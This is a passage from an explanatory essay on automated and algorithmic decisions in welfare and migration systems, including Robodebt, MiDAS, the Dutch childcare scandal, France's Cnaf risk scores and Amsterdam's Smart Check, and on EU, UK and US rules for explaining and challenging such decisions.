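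Legal clinics began hearing the same story from many clients, and a group of claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that August. It later reviewed its decisions and reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. This is some evidence that involving staff helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and 44% is still a high error rate.

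By 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million. Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The state settled for $20 million later that year, nine years after MiDAS went live.

### Repaying everything

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a learning algorithm, but a rule about repayment caused much of the harm. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their paperwork later. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, found that the officials who checked a high-scoring file weren't told what had raised its score.

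If a parent couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, officials often reclaimed the entire allowance. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 for the year, of which the state paid 90% and the parent 10%. A parent who could document only €800 of their €1,000 share had proved costs of €9,800, so the state should have paid €8,820 instead of €9,000. A proportionate demand would have been for €180, but under the rule the parent owed the full €9,000.

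The tax authority insisted that the law left it no choice, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which disqualified them from an ordinary payment plan.

Parents often couldn't find out which document was missing. Some who asked for their files received pages that the tax authority had largely blacked out. The pattern emerged because a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented many parents who had used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven and had lost their allowance in 2014. The National Ombudsman investigated and in 2017 recommended compensating them. That year an adviser inside the tax authority, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo that reached much the same conclusion, but parliament didn't see it until 2020. The news organisations *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept reporting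 on the affair, and a few members of parliament kept asking questions.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month. The state promised each victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for a full settlement.

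The Eindhoven investigation began with suspicion about the childminding agency, not a risk score, so it is hard to say how many parents the model harmed. For the parents the model selected, the cost of a small paperwork mistake depended on the repayment rule.

### When any deposit counts as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no other means of support. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes how the state vetted applicants. Under regulations passed in April 2022, people could apply only online. The social security agency automatically searched government databases and checked applicants' bank accounts, and in many cases treated the result as final.

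The agency could see that money had entered an account but not why. It could count any deposit as income, even if the money was a loan or belonged to somebody else. For example, if a woman's brother sent her R1,000 to pay for their mother's medicine, the bank record would be accurate, but the agency would be wrong to treat the money as her income. People could appeal only online, which was a further obstacle for anyone without a phone or data.

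The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The eligibility rules also changed, so the drop doesn't show that the system wrongly refused 10 million people. But the government itself estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the grant's target group, so the grant was reaching fewer than a third of them. The government also cut the grant's budget by billions of rand.

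The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court struck down several of the regulations, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed. Wits University reported that the Supreme Court of Appeal had not heard the case as of 24 August 2026, so the ruling was not yet final.

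### A scoring formula anyone can read

France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, has published the formula it uses to choose households for checks, so outsiders can examine the arithmetic. Cnaf and its local offices pay 13.8 million households, or about 32 million people. The fund calculates more than 13 million scores every month, according to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026). Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the household is more likely to have been overpaid, according to the claimants' court application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English.

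The 2026 version looks for households likely to have received over €600 too much in six months. In Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the fund says it kept to logistic regression, an old statistical method, because people can read it. The general form is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a large overpayment, each x is a fact about the household, and each b is that fact's weight. The expression p / (1 − p) is the odds. Raising e to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio, the number by which that fact multiplies the odds.

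The new model has one formula for periods before the fund began filling in people's income for them and another for periods after. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief the claimants filed in January 2026, lists odds ratios from both. In the second formula, average monthly benefits above €1,400 multiply the odds by 2.9. Receiving more than €250 a month of the top-up for low-paid workers multiplies them by 2.6, having a child over 19 by 2.1, and having a partner without work by 1.3.

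Suppose a household with none of these features has a 5% risk, which is odds of 1 to 19. For a household with all four, the odds rise by a factor of

2.9 × 2.6 × 2.1 × 1.3 ≈ 20.6

The new odds are 20.6 to 19, a probability of about 52%. (The 5% starting point is made up for the example.) The household may have reported everything correctly. It scores highly because it has a low wage, a large benefit payment and a complicated family, and files like that contain more errors.

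In France, economic vulnerability is a legally protected ground, like sex or nationality. Cnaf left out nationality, gender and address, but says it can't leave out economic circumstances because most of its benefits depend on income. La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants reply that using someone's income to calculate a benefit is different from using it to decide whom to investigate. That distinction seems right, but members of Cnaf's ethics working group concluded that the only alternative is to pick files at random, which means giving up on targeting.

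### Half of the highest scores

A ranking can magnify a difference between groups, as it did for single parents. The minutes in Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) record that 31% of single-parent files contained a long-running overpayment, compared with 18% of all files. These families made up 49% of the top 1% of scores under the previous model, but accounted for only 27% of the large, long-running overpayments.

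Staff work down a list in order of score. A group with a moderately higher average risk can dominate the top of such a list, because the top consists only of extreme cases. The working group expected single parents to make up about half of those checked if the fund checked the top 1% of households (138,000 files), and 40–43% if it checked the top 5% (690,000). Checking more households would therefore look fairer in percentage terms, but it would raise the number of single-parent families under investigation from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000.

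The programme's apparent size also depends on which checks are counted. Cnaf says the model accounted for less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024, but that total includes automatic data comparisons, which most people never notice. Among the 2.5 million checks in which staff asked for documents or met the claimant, the model's share was 6.5%, or about 160,000. Cnaf (2026) says an inspector normally examines every part of the file that can be checked, whatever led to its selection.

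The fund also says that people make the final choice of whom to check. As evidence, the working group noted that 37% of files with scores of 0.9 or more went a year without a check. But the same minutes record that staff check almost all of the top 1%. Both can be true if well over 1% of files score 0.9 or more, and in that case human discretion matters least for the households with the highest scores.

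Few claimants could have discovered any of this from their own case. According to a report on the French government site Vie publique, neither automation nor bias is directly visible from outside. La Quadrature du Net first requested the code, and Cnaf released old versions but withheld the one in use. In October 2024, fifteen organisations took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

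The organisations suing Cnaf got one of their best pieces of evidence from the fund's own statisticians, who had compared the highest-scoring households with everyone else. Cnaf gave the study to its ethics committee, and committee members who belonged to those organisations passed it on. According to La Quadrature du Net, the fund then told the court that its study wasn't reliable.

Cnaf published the source code of its new model on 15 January 2026, but five days later it was still defending the secrecy of its code in court. The claimants are challenging the fund's refusal in 2024 to abandon the system, which then used the 2018 model. By the end of January, they still hadn't seen that model's variables and weights. Households that the fund investigated in 2024 therefore can't read the formula that scored them, even though the current one is public.

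Twenty-five organisations are now on the claimants' side. La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026, but the court doesn't appear to have published a ruling by early December.

Publishing the formula also reveals nothing about checks that the formula doesn't trigger. In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) brought a separate challenge to cooperation between the police and welfare offices. It says that police requests trigger several thousand benefit checks a year and that an officer needs only to suspect an unlawful claim. A former inspector told the group that colleagues phoned police contacts to ask what their files held on a claimant. The group says inspectors also noted the number plates of cars outside a home so that police could identify the owners, which might help show that a woman who claimed to live alone had a partner. These are one party's allegations,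 though the group says the law authorises such exchanges.

The fund's model looks only for overpayments, even though mistakes also leave people with too little. Cnaf (2025) explains that 90% of underpayments eventually get corrected, compared with 40% of overpayments. This is a sensible reason for an agency with limited staff, but a family that is short of money this month may struggle while it waits for a correction. The fund does use its data to find people who may be missing out on the top-up for low-paid workers.

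It also prevents some errors before they become debts. Since March 2025, claimants across France have received income declarations for two major benefits already filled in with figures from employers' and other agencies' records. Cnaf (2026) reports that a year later, claimants accepted 96% of these declarations without asking for changes. Some may have accepted wrong figures without looking closely, so 96% isn't an accuracy rate. But claimants at least saw the agency's information before it affected their payments, whereas people in Australia often had to dispute such information years later.

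### British models in the trial and in use

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions has used a model to pick housing benefit claims for councils to review. A pilot suggested that 64% of the claims the model marked as high risk would be wrong. In use, the figure was 37% in 2020–21, 34% the next year and 37% the year after. Big Brother Watch obtained these numbers through freedom of information requests, and the *Guardian* reported in June 2024 that councils had reviewed over 200,000 households whose benefit was correct.

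A hit rate of one in three may still be much better than chance, and the households mostly lost time rather than money. The drop from 64% in the pilot is more worrying, because DWP had used the pilot to judge whether the model was worth using.

Outsiders also had to extract evidence from DWP about the model that flags requests for Universal Credit advances. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal assessment from February 2024, which predated the reassuring one that DWP published in 2025. The earlier assessment had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" between groups of claimants. DWP said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment because staff made the final decisions.

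The department's newest model, which chooses existing Universal Credit claims for review, was in a live test in November 2026. The housing benefit figures are a good reason to measure its hit rate again after the test, when many more staff use it on many more claims.

In another British case, the department had the right information and didn't use it. People who look after a disabled relative can claim Carer's Allowance if they earn less than a weekly limit, and someone who goes £1 over loses the whole week's payment. DWP received alerts from tax records when carers seemed to have earned too much, but for years it left many of the alerts unchecked. Some carers kept being overpaid and built up debts of thousands of pounds. A letter after the first alert would have prevented many of the debts. An independent review by Liz Sayce, published in November 2025, also found that the department's guidance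 on averaging irregular earnings had been wrong for years. The government agreed to reassess about 200,000 cases.

### The model Amsterdam gave up

Amsterdam tried to do nearly everything critics had asked for. After the childcare scandal, the city wanted a fairer way to decide which welfare applications to investigate, so it built a model called Smart Check. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding nationality and gender, and its designers could see how much each fact contributed to a score. The city consulted outside experts and showed the plan to a council of welfare recipients, who opposed it. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* reported on the project in 2025, after the city gave them unusually good access.

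The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The team adjusted the weight of past cases in the training data, which greatly reduced the gap on paper. In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also marked more people for investigation than caseworkers did, without being clearly better at finding flawed applications. The city abandoned it that November, after spending about €500,000 on development.

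Amsterdam's welfare agency found the fault itself within months, because it had decided in advance what to measure and was willing to stop. The harm to applicants was probably small. But the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that openness and good intentions will produce a model worth using. Removing a bias from old data didn't keep bias out of new decisions. The city still relies on its caseworkers, who have biases of their own that it is less likely to measure.

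### How much of the harm came from AI?

Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules. South Africa's system looked for deposits and matched database records. Among the large failures described here, only the Dutch one involved a model that learned from data, and that model was used alongside a repayment rule that officials and judges could have changed. These cases are therefore poor evidence about how modern AI affects welfare claimants, though they are better evidence about what happens when an agency can act on a million files without anyone reading them.

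| System | How it reached a result | Harm under way by | Agency stopped, or court ruled | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged annual income | July 2015 | November 2019 | Over 4 years |
| MiDAS | Applied fixed rules to mismatched records | October 2013 | August 2015 | 22 months |
| Dutch childcare allowance | Scored some files, reclaimed the full sum | 2014 | October 2019 | About 5 years |
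| South African grant | Checked bank deposits and databases | April 2022 | January 2025, under appeal | 33 months |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Scored applications with a learned model | Spring 2023 | November 2023 | Months |

Automation still mattered, because it let an old shortcut reach hundreds of thousands of people and left fewer staff in a position to see that it was wrong. Australian officials had sometimes averaged income before Robodebt, but staff had time to investigate only about 20,000 mismatches a year. In late 2016 the new system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. A caseworker who opened a file might also have noticed that the claimant had lost a job in June.

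Shifting the burden of proof also hid the errors from the agencies. Suppose an agency sends 100 demands for money, and 40 of them are wrong. Ten of those 40 people find their old payslips and get the debt cancelled, while the other 30 give up and pay. The agency's records show 90 debts that stood and ten that didn't, so the system appears to be 90% accurate when the true figure is 60%. If the agency later trains a model on those records, it will train it to treat the 30 who gave up as people who owed the money.

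An official could send the same unlawful demand by hand, though not to as many people, and a careful agency can automate without sending unlawful demands. If an agency had to prove each debt before collecting it, even a poor model would mostly waste the time of the agency's own staff.

We can't easily tell how typical these failures are, because we only know about the ones that somebody exposed. Systems that pay people correctly rarely lead to an inquiry, so the famous cases probably make automation look worse than it usually is. But the exposures also depended on luck. Many of González Pérez's clients had used the same childminding agency, and Michigan's legal clinics saw enough similar cases to recognise a pattern. If the same errors had affected people scattered across the country, with different lawyers or none, each might have looked like someone who had lost some paperwork.

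## Can a person still challenge a decision?

Someone who has wrongly lost a benefit or a visa has to do five things to get it back:

1. Learn that somebody made a decision.
2. Find out the grounds for it.
3. Get evidence that the grounds are wrong.
4. Reach a reviewer who has the power to change it.
5. Get a remedy before the harm becomes permanent.

Suppose a challenge has five steps, and 80% of the people who reach each step get past it. Then about 33% (0.8⁵) of those who start get the decision corrected. If the agency gave everyone a perfect explanation, so that nobody got stuck on the grounds for the decision, the share would rise to 41% (0.8⁴). The numbers are invented, but they show why a right to an explanation may not help much on its own.

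Opacity can block any of these steps. Michigan sent fraud questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking. Canadian visa applicants are told that their funds were insufficient, but not how much would have been enough. Australians needed payslips from years earlier to disprove a debt. DWP's reviewers can't tell a claimant why the model picked their request. A remedy can also come too late, as when a visa arrives after the birth it was meant for.

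### Decisions that nobody announces

An agency normally has to tell claimants when it refuses their claims, but often doesn't have to tell them when it picks their claims for checking or moves them to a slower queue. Suppose two people claim the same benefit on the same day. A model rates one claim as low risk, and the agency pays it in two days. The model rates the other as high risk, and staff spend six weeks checking it before they pay in full. The agency's records show both claims as approved. The person who waited may have fallen behind on rent, but has no refusal to appeal and doesn't know that the other claim went faster.

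*La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), by France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, describes a similar gap. When staff at a family benefits office check a file on paper and suspect fraud, they send it to the fraud unit with an internal note giving their reasons. They don't tell the claimant about the transfer or the note. The claimant first learns of the changes from a letter that revises their benefits and demands money back.

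Checks can be a burden even when they find nothing. In 2024 the family branch made 2.5 million checks, on documents or in person, and classed 49,000 files as fraudulent. Many of the checks were for mistakes, not fraud, but people still had to find the documents and worry about the result.

French law requires an agency to disclose when it bases a decision about someone even partly on an algorithm. The health insurance fund and the farmers' fund deny that this rule covers the tools they use to choose whom to check. The Défenseur des droits thinks it applies whenever an algorithm helped select the file. The dispute is over whether choosing someone for a check is part of the decision that follows.

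Agencies reasonably object to announcing every choice, because staff sort cases all day and a letter each time would overwhelm claimants and warn anyone with something to hide. These are better reasons to tell people afterwards than to never tell them.

### Scores that count as decisions

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 restricts, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

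Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them about as seriously. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

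The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because an agency can have an official sign whatever the model recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to use in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA wouldn't reveal how it weighted the applicant's data, and argued that it only supplied scores while lenders made the decisions. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because SCHUFA had calculated it.

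The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, neither the lender nor the company that produced the score would have owed the applicant an explanation. The ruling matters beyond credit because agencies also use risk scores that staff may rarely question. The Défenseur des droits argues that Article 22 could apply to a risk score if a high score plays a determining role in launching a benefit check. This is plausible, since French inspectors check almost everyone in the top 1% of the family fund's scores. A court would still have to find that a check affects someone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

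A mobile phone company in Austria refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated their credit as too poor. In February 2025 the court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form they can understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be.

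Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. This helps someone who can get a case before a judge, but the dispute was over a €10 phone contract, and few people would spend years in court over that.

### What the Digital Omnibus changes

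The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that covers decisions made by human officials as well as solely automated ones. Under Article 86, a person can ask an institution to explain what part an AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have been based on the output of a "high-risk" system and have seriously affected the person. The high-risk list includes many systems for hiring, credit, public benefits and migration.

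It is less clear when people can start using this right. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that in June the Council approved the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the *National Law Review*, this part took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

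Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. An institution could therefore argue that it does not have to explain its decisions yet. People who want an explanation before December 2027 would do better to rely on the GDPR where they can.

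The GDPR hasn't changed so far, but the European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records. They would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into something closer to a list of permitted uses. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, they would also let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The organisation would still have to show that the request was unfounded or excessive, but only to a "reasonable level".

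This could matter a great deal to people preparing a challenge, because they often want the data as evidence. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could get a free copy of their dental records even if they meant to use them to sue the dentist. The proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU, according to a trade union institute's study that Turki (2026) reports on in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. In one of their cases, an Amsterdam appeal court found in 2023 that humans played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers.

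Member states have resisted some of these changes. An early draft of their common position appeared to drop the rewriting of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its final position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February. Articles 15 and 22 stand as they are until the institutions agree.

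### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

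Under the new rules, a decision is automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". This is clearer than "solely", and an official who just clicks "approve" shouldn't count as meaningful involvement. But ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful. The safeguards probably don't cover DWP's fraud model for advances, since a member of staff reviews each flagged request. A delay of a day or so may also be too minor to count as a significant decision.

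In American law, the right to challenge a government decision depends first on what the person stands to lose, not on the technology used to make the decision. The Constitution forbids the government to take someone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. The Court weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government.

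This test can favour automation, because a judge may see less need for extra safeguards if a model makes fewer mistakes than officials did. Pamuk notes in *Beyond Transparency* that legal scholars often conclude that quite minimal explanations would satisfy existing American rules. But a judge can't assess the risk of a mistake without evidence about the model's errors, and the agency may be keeping that evidence secret.

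Courts have differed on whether decisions about people can rely on secret formulas. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, even though the defendant, Eric Loomis, couldn't examine the formula. It required warnings about the score's limits and said the score mustn't decide the sentence. In 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to pursue a due process claim because they couldn't check the secret calculations that could get them fired, and the school district later settled.

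Due process also leaves many people out. It generally doesn't bind private companies, and someone who has only applied for a job or been picked for an audit may have lost nothing that it protects. In March 2025 the State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk cites a report of 1,400 visa revocations in its first month and a half. The government gave the students no evidence. It first cited a 1952 immigration law, and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. A student given only that explanation couldn't tell whether a post had led to the revocation, or which post to defend.

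In one area American law is more specific than the GDPR. Lenders who refuse credit must give the main reasons, whatever method they used.

### "You would have been approved if …"

The Austrian ruling suggests one way to explain a model without revealing how it works. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions in 2017. If f is the model and x is the facts about a rejected applicant, the program looks for the smallest change that leads to approval:

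minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approve

Here x′ is the changed set of facts and d measures how far it is from the real one.

Suppose a lender gives 10 points for every €1,000 of savings and 5 points for every year in the applicant's current job, and approves anyone with 60. An applicant with €2,000 and four years has 20 + 20 = 40 points. The lender could truthfully tell them any of the following:

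- You would have been approved with €4,000 in savings.
- You would have been approved with eight years in your job.
- You would have been approved with €3,000 in savings and six years in your job.

Suppose the applicant really has been in the job for eight years and the lender's file is wrong. The answer about years would expose the mistake at once, while the answer about savings would lead them to save €2,000 unnecessarily. Both are correct counterfactuals, but only the first helps the applicant challenge the decision, and the lender chooses which to give.

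Discrimination raises a similar problem. Designers are usually advised to leave facts that people can't change out of explanations, since nobody can act on "you would have been approved if you were a man". But that would be the most useful part of the explanation for someone suing the lender for discrimination.

Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, has a more basic objection. She accepts that a correct counterfactual gives people more power to get what they want, but thinks it also gives the institution more power over them. Someone who learns that they need more money in the bank to get a residence permit still doesn't know why that amount matters or whether the procedure is reliable. They can only decide whether to comply, and they have little choice if they badly need the permit.

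Her most troubling example is child protection. Some American authorities use models to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. If such a model gave counterfactuals, they might list the changes parents would need to make to keep their child, such as stopping drinking, getting mental health treatment or moving house. Parents would probably try to comply even if the advice made no sense to them, whereas they could argue with a social worker who made the same demands.

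Pamuk thinks publishing more about the model wouldn't solve this. Engineers often explain a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it, and someone has to judge which details the imitation can leave out. Most people then need an expert to interpret the result. Officials often need one too, and may end up relying on the company that sold them the system. So people who couldn't check the agency's decision have to trust an expert they can't check either.

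Pamuk's alternative is a "system-level justification", in which officials would have to defend in public the goal they gave the system, how well it meets that goal, and who gains or loses from it. For "Catch and Revoke", they would have to explain how they defined support for terrorism, whose posts they trained the system on, and how many wrongful revocations they would accept to catch one real sympathiser.

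Pamuk argues that this worked in England in 2020, after the government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic. The exam regulator used a formula (not machine learning) that combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. By her account, the formula broke no law. But once people understood the government's aims and who had been harmed by them, they protested, and two senior officials lost their posts.

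The case also shows that a justification depends on much else to work. The students all got their results on the same day, and each could compare the grade with what they had expected. Scattered benefit claimants rarely have that advantage. Technical disclosure probably helped too, because the regulator had published a report of over 300 pages on its method, and statisticians and journalists criticized it in detail. Pamuk worries about dependence on experts, but it was useful here because some of the experts didn't work for the government.

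A system-level justification can't replace individual reasons either. Even if it persuades everyone that an agency's fraud model is fair overall, the agency could still have the wrong rent on one claimant's file. Gilad Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes combining the two levels by publishing a system's principles, sending plain-language reasons for serious decisions and guaranteeing an impartial review. It cites research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they get an explanation they understand. But a well-written letter could also persuade someone to accept a mistake.

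### When accused claimants get to answer

An explanation is of limited use if people receive it after the agency has decided. The Défenseur des droits compared at what stage French benefit funds let people respond to a suspicion of fraud.

| Fund | What the person receives first | When the 10% surcharge for fraud arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Family benefits | A demand for repayment, before any word of possible fraud | With the fraud and penalty notices, after a chance to reply |
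| Pensions | A demand for repayment, before any word of possible fraud | Before a chance to reply |
| Health insurance | The alleged facts and the demand together | Before a chance to reply |

The ombudsman considers the surcharge a punishment, which would mean the pension and health funds are breaking their duty to hear people before punishing them. When funds suspect fraud or a false declaration, they can also reclaim payments from five years back instead of two, or ten instead of three, and they don't always tell people that this suspicion is why the bill is so large.

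Since 2018, French law has required bad faith for a finding of fraud. But the family branch instructs its staff to suspect fraud whenever a claimant has spent more than 92 days abroad in a year, whether or not they knew the limit. One local office suspected fraud in every paper check that found an overpayment above €5,000. In a pension case, a man who couldn't read French answered "yes" to questions on a form about whether he owned property and had other income, but didn't fill in the details. The fund classed this as fraud, though someone trying to hide property would be unlikely to answer "yes".

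When a family benefits office suspects someone after a visit, it sends them a summary of the findings and gives them ten days to comment. Offices often send the full investigation report only to people who ask for it, and some of them struggle to get it. Claimants without the full report are at a serious disadvantage, because its findings stand unless the claimant disproves them.

The appeal form can also lead claimants to admit a debt they want to dispute. They have to choose one box, although many want both to dispute the debt and to say that they can't afford it. One option reads, in translation, "I understand this decision but I have difficulty repaying". Someone who picks it is asking the fund to reduce or cancel the debt, which legally counts as admitting that they owe it, but the form doesn't explain this.

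In 2023, commissions reviewing suspected fraud confirmed it in 92% of files. Staff drop weaker cases before this stage, so even a careful commission could confirm a high share. But the Défenseur des droits found that commissions trusted the files almost automatically and had little time for each. For losses below €15,700, members could include people who had helped build the accusation. These problems can arise without AI, and its report left out the family fund's scoring model because of a pending court case. But models and data matching can send many more people through this procedure without giving their answers any more influence on the decision.

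### Do human reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

European and British law rely on human involvement as a safeguard, so it matters whether people correct models or just agree with them. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. Those with the computer had stopped looking at the dials, so when it failed to give a prompt, they responded to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for people who had no computer.

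Later research found that people don't always defer to algorithms. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants didn't follow an algorithm's advice any more than the same advice from a human expert. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score for each child. A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the model alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children it sent for investigation. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. An earlier study there found that staff were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault.

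More recent experiments are less reassuring. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one. In another 2025 study, by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people chose job candidates with advice from a simulated language model. With neutral advice or none, they picked white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the model was severely biased, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

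The Allegheny staff had local knowledge, years of practice and reasons to distrust the score, while the people in the hiring study had a few CVs and no stake in the outcome. Office workers with a large caseload could resemble either group. Officials who don't see the score, such as those reviewing DWP's flagged requests, can't defer to it in the same way.

Disagreeing with the model isn't enough either. Suppose a model gets 20 cases out of 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects ten of these but also overturns ten of the 80 it got right. The reviewer has changed 20 decisions, which looks like independence, but there are still 20 mistakes. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, led by Michelle Vaccaro, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together did help when the person was better than the AI to begin with.

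Most of these experiments tested people making a decision for the first time, not hearing an appeal. On appeal, the claimant can bring a new document or explain an odd payment, so the reviewer may have information that the model never had. For years, British tribunals have found in the claimant's favour in more than half of the cases they hear about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that half of all decisions are wrong. But it shows that reviewers change many decisions when they are independent of the agency, hear from the claimant and can substitute their own judgement.

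### When automation makes a challenge easier

Software can log the data and the version of the rules behind each decision, so a reviewer can correct one fact and run the case again. If a claimant uploads a missing payslip, the agency could recalculate the benefit in minutes instead of putting the file at the back of a queue.

Automation also makes it easier to find everyone affected by the same mistake. An agency can search for every case in which a program misapplied a rule, whereas it may have to reread every file if 50 caseworkers misunderstood the rule in different ways. Michigan could review the fraud findings its software had made alone, and Australia could identify the debts that relied on averaged income. Their records made correction practical, but both governments acted only after lawsuits. Such records could also let an agency correct every affected case after one successful appeal,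 including those of people who never learned they had grounds to challenge the decision.

These benefits depend on what the agency stores and for how long. Once the EU's postponed duties apply, organisations that use high-risk systems will generally have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If someone hears about a decision a year later, the agency may already have lawfully deleted the log.

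## Can people still oversee institutions together?

Even a good appeal process can miss wrongs that don't show up in any single case. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 6% of applicants from one town and 10% from another. A refused applicant from the second town might win an appeal, but they couldn't tell from their own file that the agency wrongly refuses people from their town more often. If that applicant found 50 applicants from each town, they should expect about three wrong refusals from the first town and five from the second, a difference that chance often produces. With 1,000 from each town, they should expect about 60 and 100. If the error rates were the same, a gap that large would appear only about once in a thousand such samples.

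They would also need to hear from people whose claims were approved, because 100 refusals are far more worrying among 1,000 applicants than among 10,000. Forums like the ones Canadian visa applicants use mostly attract people with a problem. Collective oversight therefore tends to depend on an organization that sees many cases, such as a union, a newspaper or the legal clinics that noticed Michigan's false fraud findings.

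AI could weaken this oversight in two ways. People may not notice that they share a grievance if an institution treats each of them differently. And if they think someone is watching, they may avoid the groups where they would compare experiences.

### A pay cut that nobody can see

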